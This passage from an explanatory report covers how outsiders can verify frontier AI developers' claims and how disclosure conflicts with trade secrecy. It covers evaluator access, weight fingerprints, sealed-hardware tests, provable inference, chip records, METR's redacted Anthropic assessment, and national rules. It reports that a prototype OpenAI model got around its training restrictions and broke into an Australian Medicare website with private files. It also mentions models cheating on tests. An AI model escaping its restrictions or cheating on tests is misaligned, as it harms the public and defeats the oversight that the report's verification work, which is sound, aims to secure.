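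Outside checks also depend on the evaluator's competence, which an official body could certify through accreditation. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An accreditor could give candidates a model with a hidden fault, as Anthropic did with its four teams, and would learn far more from seeing who found it than from checking their paperwork. Evaluators have also begun to set standards for the conditions they work under. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

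Employees may know about documents that an auditor doesn't know to ask for. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes every other check more reliable, because a company that hides a bad result risks being reported by anyone who saw it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line in 2024, and its policy recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. These protections help only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

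### A fingerprint for the weights

Outsiders can use software to check some claims they would otherwise have to trust, such as whether the released model is the one that was tested. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

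The evaluator has the developer compute a fingerprint of the model file when the test begins, then prints it in the report. At release, someone computes the fingerprint of the released file and compares the two. Software can do this in minutes, even for a very large model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file and make the comparison.

With a closed model, the outsider has to know that the fingerprint came from the file the servers are using, which the fingerprint itself can't show. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint even when the model behaves almost identically. Testers should test the compressed version, or repeat their main tests on it. The report also needs to record filters and tools separately, because these can change without affecting the weights.

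### Tests inside sealed hardware

An evaluator may not want to show a developer its test questions, which the developer could use in training, while the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. Some processors offer a way out called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test, and each inspects it.
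2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and issues a signed certificate containing the program's fingerprint. The key for the signature comes from the chip's manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score with a fingerprint of the weights, and erases the rest.

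In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this, called *Attestable Audits*, and used it to run standard benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered a sealed mode since the H100, so testing larger models this way should be feasible. Published measurements suggest this mode slows typical use of a language model by only a few per cent.

The seal is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it runs tests in its own data centre. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. Testing at a neutral site would help, if the developer agreed to send its weights there.

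A certificate shows that a particular program ran on particular weights, but not that the test was any good. If the hardware releases only the score, the evaluator also can't read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or failed for a silly reason, a check that careful testers consider essential. Sealed hardware therefore looks more suitable for large sets of secret questions than for long hacking exercises.

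### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An AI developer could use one by first publishing a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them. Later, the developer could prove that those weights gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, and anyone could check the proof against the commitment. If an evaluator records the commitment during a test, users can later confirm that the same model is answering them.

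Provable inference was long too slow for large models. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and several partners published a prototype called FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. In that test, committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes a checker about 17 seconds to verify.

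Producing the proofs takes the most computing. A single H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second, so a request of about 1,000 tokens takes around nine seconds. This uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. No company would do this for every answer, but spot checks could be practical. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, checking proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would expose it 95% of the time, and one H100 could produce those proofs in about 47 minutes. For this to work, the provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the checker had picked, and its ordinary servers would have to do the arithmetic exactly as the prover does.

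Long tests would take much longer to prove. At the same speed, an H100 would need ten and a half days to prove one of AISI's hacking attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens.

FlashProve includes a formal mathematical proof that its protocol is sound, but it does not guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the working code agree in every detail. The program that produces proofs has not been formally checked. A bug there might leak information about the weights, though it could not by itself make a correct verifier accept a false proof. Even a perfect proof from this program shows only which model gave an answer. It does not show whether the developer's filters were on, whether the test was too easy, or whether the company has a far more capable model that it never disclosed.

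### Records of chip use

An inspector could look for a model that a company has not disclosed by looking for the computing used to train it. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day per chip. A model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 30,000 chips for a little over three months. A company that had to account for how it used each of its chips would struggle to hide a run of that size.

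Shavit set out a design for such records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough training records to show how it had arrived at those weights, and inspectors would rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one, and a sample of 300 would very probably expose a hidden run that occupied 1% of all the chips throughout.

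Checking training records is the least developed of the technical tools. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways of doing it in 2023, but on models far smaller than today's frontier models, and the cost at full scale is still a guess. The records also wouldn't show improvements that need little computing, such as a better scaffold. Above all, inspectors would have to know where all the chips are. They could find out through sales records and site visits if a company cooperates, but this would be much harder between rival states.

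## What must be disclosed, and what may stay secret?

Transcripts, weights, training records and chip logs would all help an outsider check a developer's claims, but developers have reasons to keep them all private, some of them good. A detailed account of how a company trained its best model would let rivals copy work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a detailed account of how testers got past the safeguards would help criminals get past them too. However, companies can also use secrecy to hide bad results, and outsiders usually can't tell why a company is keeping something secret.

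### Four kinds of transparency

People who call for "algorithmic transparency" may want any of four things. Public documentation sets out what a model can do, how the developer tested it and which safety rules the company follows. A training-data summary describes the material the model learned from. An explanation of an individual decision gives a person the reasons a system denied her a loan or a job. Regulatory access lets officials examine code, weights or internal records withheld from the public.

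More disclosure does not always help the person who asked for it. A bank could give a rejected applicant the complete code of its scoring system without helping her understand her own case. A one-page explanation is of little use to an evaluator, who can do a great deal with the model's weights. The table lists the information each audience can use and what a rival or an attacker could do with it.

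| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs | What a competitor could gain | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, including researchers | Whether the developer is managing its risks | Safety framework, test methods and results, summary of training data | Data sources and a rough idea of resources | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, and where safeguards are weak |
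| Business customer | Whether the model suits its product | Known limits, error rates, conditions of testing | Weak points to use in a sales pitch | Inputs that make the product fail |
| Affected person | Whether to challenge a decision | The factors in her own case and what would have changed the result | A little about the scoring method, or more from many cases | Ways to game the score |
| Evaluator | What the model can do and how it behaves | A version without safeguards, internal results, sometimes weights and training data | Training methods, if the evaluator leaks them | A model without safeguards, or gaps in monitoring |
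| Regulator | Whether to order a change | Risk assessments, incident records, code or weights on request | The same methods, if officials leak them | Flaws that nobody has yet repaired |

The public is the hardest audience to serve, because whatever a company publishes also reaches its rivals and anyone planning an attack. Evaluators and regulators need much more sensitive material, but there are few of them, and they can face penalties under a contract or statute for leaking it.

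### What developers publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of public disclosure. It is the third edition of an academic survey that began in 2023. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. They include a developer's five main sources of each kind of data, the hardware used in training, and whether outsiders tested the model for risks.

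The 13 companies scored about 41 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the survey's history. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies that publish their models' weights were not always open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential of these companies, averaged only 30.

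The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling back. Mistral lost 37 points in the last year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six or fewer. Part of the fall comes from changes to the survey, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

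Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used in training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. They published many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memorized answers.

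Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosure about data and other resources. This is probably because business customers, unlike members of the public, can ask difficult questions before they sign a contract. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which probably have more valuable methods to protect.

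The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether its precautions worked, and it counts a point for energy use the same as a point for risk testing. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is safe. The 2025 edition also predates California's frontier law, so it is best read as a record of mostly voluntary disclosure.

### What trade-secret law protects

Companies that refuse to disclose something often call it a trade secret, a term with a fairly narrow legal meaning. Under the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. American federal law and the EU's 2016 directive use much the same definition.

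Trade secret law forbids people to obtain a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it allows them to discover the same thing for themselves. A rival that works out the same training method independently, or infers it by studying a product it has lawfully bought, has generally done nothing wrong, although developers' terms of use may restrict such study. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once the information is public, which helps explain why companies fight disclosure laws so hard.

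A frontier developer's training methods and data mixture fit the definition of a trade secret well. So do its failed experiments, since knowing about them would spare a rival from repeating them. A bad safety result fits poorly because, although customers might leave if they heard about it, a rival could not use it to build anything. The company could argue that a rival would use the result in advertising, which gives it some case for secrecy, but the law was meant to protect know-how rather than reputation.

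Trade-secret law does not give companies a general right to withhold information from regulators. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in force any rule that requires companies to give information to public authorities. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected legal violation. Disputes are harder when the information would go to a private person or the general public.

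### A customer who wanted an explanation

SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* recounts how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the agency had neither provided this nor properly explained why it couldn't. Another court then had to decide what the agency must disclose to her in practice, and asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

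The court's February 2025 ruling, summarised in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the company to explain the decision so that the customer can understand and challenge it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not meet this duty, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

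Suppose a company requires a score of 60 points and a customer has 52. The company could tell her that she lost 10 points for moving house twice in a year and would otherwise have passed. She can then check whether she moved twice, and a rival learns very little. But a rival could work out the scoring formula from many precise explanations. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 factors plus a constant, the formula has 21 unknown numbers, and a rival with the exact scores and data of 21 sufficiently different customers could solve for all of them. Rounding the figures, or naming only the factors that decided the case, makes this much harder.

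The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure, so the customer doesn't learn the secret just by disputing it. According to the court's press release, as reproduced by Lawyers Week, a country's law also may not impose a blanket rule against access when a trade secret is at stake.

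This seems a good way to settle such disputes, because neither the company nor the person seeking the information judges the claim of secrecy. But it is slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract. The case reached the EU court in 2022, nearly three years before the ruling, and the Austrian court still had to apply the answer.

The ruling covers automated decisions about individuals, so it does not give anyone a general right to inspect frontier models. A company would find it harder to comply with the ruling if it used such a model to make the decision. A language model can write plausible reasons for rejecting a job application, but those reasons may leave out what influenced the result. The company would do better to rerun the application, changing one detail at a time, and report which changes altered the outcome.

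### xAI against California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), including the sources or owners of the data, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to small models as well as frontier ones.

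Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, days before the state's training data law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, xAI relied on three amendments to the US Constitution: the First, which limits the government's power to compel speech; the Fifth, which forbids it to take property without compensation; and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process.

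A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, 2026), because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional, because the standard for emergency relief is demanding. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

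xAI's property argument has some precedent behind it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. A pesticide maker that submitted safety data knowing that the government might disclose them had no claim, because it got permission to sell its product in return. California gives AI developers no comparable permit. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. A federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law in 2002 that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

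But a cigarette recipe is far more specific than a high-level summary. A rival might profit from an exact list of xAI's datasets and their proportions, but it would gain almost nothing from learning that the data include copyrighted books or people's names. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming ownership of information that it took from others. This only partly answers xAI, because a company's selection of public material can be a trade secret even if no single item is. A better answer is that California can ask for most of the twelve topics without exposing the selection.

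CAIDP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which is some evidence that compliance is manageable, but may also mean that the law lets companies publish very vague summaries. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California on the First Amendment claim and argues that governments need considerable freedom to require accurate information about commercial products. Without such laws, each company decides what to disclose. At the time of the 2025 index, xAI disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI.

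The summaries matter less for safety than the lawsuit suggests. It is hard to tell from a list of data sources whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A list that showed which dangerous material a developer had removed could even help an attacker, who might train an open-weight model on that material. It would be more useful to require developers to disclose whether their training data contained the questions in their published tests, and rivals would learn almost nothing from the answer.

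### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements may also restrict a government's power to inspect code. The USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, bars each country from demanding source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over code that could then reach local competitors.

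An exception in the USMCA lets regulators and courts require a company to make its code available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. The ban in the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, covers only mass-market software and leaves out software used for critical infrastructure. The CPTPP lets governments require changes to code that breaks their laws, but it has no express exception for investigations. Both agreements also have broader exceptions, including one for essential security interests.

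The dispute is largely about the word "specific". Suppose Canada wanted to examine the code of every American frontier system before it went on sale. Critics of these clauses argue that such routine checks are not specific investigations, so a regulator would have to wait until it suspected something. They also point out that the exception covers regulators and courts but does not mention independent auditors or researchers. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in 2022 that such clauses would make software companies less accountable. Defenders reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad enough to cover a routine check of a named product, and that without the clause a government could use safety as a pretext for taking code. The United States put the clause in the USMCA, but in 2023 it withdrew support for a similar one at the World Trade Organization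 to keep more room to regulate technology companies.

For frontier models, these clauses are probably less of an obstacle than critics of digital trade rules fear. Programmers write source code but not weights, so the ban probably does not cover weights. It does not cover test results, incident records or the right to send prompts to a running model, which most evaluations rely on. The clauses could still prevent routine inspection of training code or of the software that filters a model's answers. Legislators can avoid most of this difficulty by basing routine duties on tests and documents, and requesting code only when investigating a specific system. The European Union belongs to neither agreement, though several of its own trade agreements contain similar clauses.

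### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The clearest recent conflict between disclosure and secrecy concerns METR's assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

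Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, whereas the terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team limit redactions to set categories. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

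Readers can still examine part of the case. METR used a version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The redacted evidence might help readers choose between these explanations. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its redaction more serious because other specialists might have interpreted it differently.

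The missing forecasts and bottlenecks also matter for policy, because a legislator considering a limit on how fast AI may improve itself needs to know whether the acceleration will continue. METR's public estimate mainly describes what has already happened.

A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, it had no specific redactions to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report nevertheless relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out. A company can also withhold information from the evaluator. Halfway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more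 capable, and the public knows this only because METR disclosed it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. That is a fair defence of redactions under a voluntary arrangement, but it would not justify them under a law that obliged Anthropic to cooperate. Mowshowitz himself suggests that Congress should use its power to demand the full report.

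### Is the reason commercial, protective or reputational?

Anthropic's October statement on evaluators gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies also withhold information to avoid looking bad, though they seldom admit it. These three reasons justify different amounts of secrecy.

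Commercial secrets protect a company's investment, and the case for keeping them weakens as rivals catch up. Protecting that investment is also not a good reason to withhold information from an official who builds no models and can keep it confidential. Security secrets, such as a working jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw in a company's monitoring, protect other people and should stay secret until somebody fixes the problem. Instructions for a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely. Reputation alone is a poor reason to withhold evidence of danger, because the danger that embarrasses the company is what the public needs to know about.

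Anthropic's explanation combines commercial and safety reasons. If rapid progress in AI is dangerous, helping every developer go faster could harm the public as well as Anthropic's profits. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, so the argument is at least consistent with his stated views. It is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

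There is little sign that Anthropic redacted passages mainly to protect its reputation. It let METR publish the uncomfortable finding that the company was speeding up while its chief executive called for restraint. But investors might welcome that finding, so its publication doesn't settle the question. Only someone who has read the redacted passages could say whether all of them would help a rival.

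A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted report or the missing information, but on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide either. She accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case against publication but arguing that it "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

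Byrne has the stronger argument on the stated reason, because a parliamentary committee does not train models. Anthropic could still object that every new reader makes a leak more likely, and politicians and their staff may be less used to protecting technical secrets than METR is. That is a reason to negotiate how the committee sees the report, such as in a supervised reading room, but not to refuse access.

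Some information that companies call commercially sensitive would make their rivals safer if it were shared. Cotra argues that developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publishing evidence also lets outside scientists reach their own conclusions and judge whether an evaluator did good work. She describes a report on the Hugging Face break-in as a fairly successful example, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. A useful test for a redaction would be whether the passage mainly shows how to build a more capable model or how to control one. Some passages will do both, but a company that redacts its monitoring methods on commercial grounds should have to explain why withholding them is better for other developers.

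The commercial cost of disclosure also depends on what everyone else discloses. A company that publishes its methods alone helps its rivals, but when all companies publish, each also learns from the others. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) discusses an extreme version, in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code, would be open to everyone. This would remove much of the incentive to hide methods, but it would also reveal those methods to attackers, and it would need an agreement far beyond anything the two governments have reached. Even so, the reasoning supports modest legal duties that apply to every developer, because they cost each company less than voluntary openness would.

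### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

Confidential filing meets most commercial objections. The developer gives the whole document to an authority, which may use it but not publish it. American freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give to federal agencies from public release. The public has to trust the officials who read the filing, so the arrangement works only if those officials understand what they are reading. In the British case, the AI Security Institute, which has the technical staff and already works with Anthropic, could read the full METR report and brief the committee.

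Public summaries take little effort to produce, but companies can write them with almost no information in them. They are more useful if a regulator sets the headings and asks for ranges instead of exact figures. A developer that doesn't want to reveal exactly how much computation it used could state that the total was between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. METR's assessment could perhaps have given similar ranges for progress in each stage of training. A determined rival might still learn something by combining ranges with other clues, but ranges let readers check whether a conclusion is roughly plausible.

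If a developer removes passages, it should state what kind of information it removed, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. California's frontier law already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the removed text for five years. METR also addresses the last point in its own reports, stating in its spring assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a company removed a customer's name or the central evidence.

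A company that must give reasons for its redactions may still redact too much, since an extra redaction does it almost no harm. Preventing this requires a neutral reviewer who reads the original. METR did so in its March review of Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic had admitted it voluntarily, and METR could criticise a redaction but not reverse it. The terms of a review can be even stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their whole review, although it removed nothing. The Dun & Bradstreet procedure is stronger because an authority or court makes the final decision. A frontier AI law could use a similar procedure for disputed redactions and let the reviewer order the company to publish anything it had no good reason to hide.

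Delayed publication suits commercial secrets best. AI is improving so fast that a training method that gives a company a short lead now will probably be much less useful to a rival a year later. Delay works poorly for evidence that people need to make a decision soon. A forecast of how fast AI will improve in 2027 is of little use to legislators if they first read it in 2028. An authority should therefore see such evidence at once, even if the public has to wait.

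A company might also be tempted to edit an embarrassing document before the delay ends. If it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text when it released the redacted version, anyone could check, once the full text came out, that the company had not changed it.

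## Can one country's rules bind developers abroad?

Most governments have no frontier developer at home to which rules on testing, audits and redactions would apply, but they do have users. A government can make compliance with its rules a condition of serving those users, as the EU AI Act does. A foreign developer must then comply everywhere, comply only in that country, or leave that market.

A developer leaves a country's market if following the country's rule would cost more than the market is worth to it, both when it follows the rule worldwide and when it follows it only there. If it stays, it follows the rule everywhere when that costs less than following it only in that country, which also means paying for a separate version.

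Suppose a mid-sized country is worth $40 million a year to a developer and requires a test that costs $10 million. The developer will probably stay, and because everyone uses the same model, people abroad benefit from the test too. Suppose the country instead requires a 30-day government review. Delaying the launch worldwide might cost $300 million, while delaying it only in that country would cost about $3 million, so the developer will launch elsewhere first and the review will change only that country's launch date.

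V also includes the precedent a country's rules set for other governments. A developer might leave a profitable market to discourage other governments from copying that country's rules, or stay in an unprofitable one to keep a government's goodwill.

### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article by Columbia University legal scholar Anu Bradford, described how companies come to follow one market's rules worldwide. Companies had adopted EU rules, such as those on chemicals and privacy, far beyond Europe without any treaty. Bradford argued that this happens when a government with a large market wants strict rules and can enforce them, when the customers cannot move away, and when making separate local versions of the product is costly.

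Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act. They expected parts of it to spread, especially through large American companies whose products are high-risk under the act. But they wrote before ChatGPT and before the act included duties for frontier models, so Bradford's conditions are worth testing again.

The EU's market is large enough for its rules to bind developers abroad, with about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world's output. Most leading Western developers have signed its code of practice, and Meta, which refused, still sells there. Britain accounts for about 3% of world output and Australia for less than 2%, so they have much less bargaining power.

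Regulators everywhere have limited capacity to enforce such rules. Even the EU's AI Office has only a small safety team, and many smaller countries have less to spend. *Red warning light*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, puts the budget of Singapore's AI safety institute at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years. By contrast, OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. A small agency can still check whether a company has filed a report, but it will struggle to tell whether the testing behind the report was any good.

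Bradford's third condition is that the rules target consumers rather than capital, because capital can more easily move out of a regulator's reach. A bank can move its money abroad to escape a financial rule, but a person in Lyon won't move abroad to use a chatbot. The same is true of most users of frontier models, though a multinational company can move some of its AI work to an office abroad, and anyone with suitable hardware can switch to an open-weight model.

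The last condition depends on which part of the product the rule affects. Training a second frontier model for one country would be extremely expensive, so developers will tend to apply a rule everywhere if it changes the weights or the security around them. But they can easily vary filters, features, age checks and launch dates by country. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly observed that separate versions cost more if they have to diverge early in development.

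A company can give users different legal rights in different places even when it would be costly to build separate versions of its product. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America off terms governed by Irish law, which would have brought them under the new rules.

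For frontier AI, the Brussels effect should therefore be strong for testing and the security of model weights, but weak for filters and release dates. As with California's law, this is hard to confirm from companies' behavior because several acted before any law required them to.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model reached a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact on government systems minor but the delay "completely unacceptable".

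On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers. They would have to secure their models throughout development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report security incidents to the government, allow independent assessment, publish and maintain a safety framework, and adapt as technology and rules change (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). Lexie White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that a new regulator, working with Australia's AI Safety Institute, would check compliance and could impose "significant" penalties.

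The duties would apply to companies "seeking to operate" in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Australia would therefore use access to its market to control conduct abroad. A rule covering only products on sale in Australia would have missed the model that broke into the portal, because that model was still in training. A rule requiring companies that sell in Australia to secure and report on all their models would have covered it. Even that rule would not cover a developer with no Australian business, whose agents can reach a government website just as easily.

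The government had not set a date for introducing the bill, which would also cover copyright and renewable energy for data centres. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, and the legislation will have to turn that definition into a threshold. It will also have to specify how quickly companies must report, who may assess a model, how large the penalties are, and whether the regulator can stop a release. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is to coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

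OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. It has reason to stay on good terms because it is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, and wants the country to attract the computing used to train models. A data centre gives the government something it can regulate directly, but the developer can threaten to cancel the investment, so it is not obvious which side gains more leverage.

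Australia's best protection against companies leaving is that its plan contains few new requirements. The EU and California already require risk assessments, safety frameworks and incident reports in some form, and Illinois requires an outside audit. A developer that meets those requirements has already paid most of the cost of complying with Australia's plan, so even a small market should be worth the remaining cost.

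### Britain's fear of losing access

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. In a BBC interview on 6 December, he said the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, also reports that Reynolds considers having rules with nobody to regulate as bad as having all the players and no rules. Britain relies instead on existing regulators, each overseeing AI in its own sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

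The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had urged American and Chinese developers to let independent testers examine new models before releasing them. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said, as Constantin (2026) reports in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She compared such testing to the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines, and included open-weight models in her request, according to Business Quarter. She and Reynolds disagree less than it seems, because she wants independent testing to become the norm and addressed her request to developers, while Reynolds objects to making it a legal duty in one country.

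The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does want a law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model or halt its deployment. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee says does not guarantee access before release or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee also describes most leading developers as outside Britain's jurisdiction, which is true of their laboratories but not of their British sales. According to Constantin, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the conditions for selling AI in Britain.

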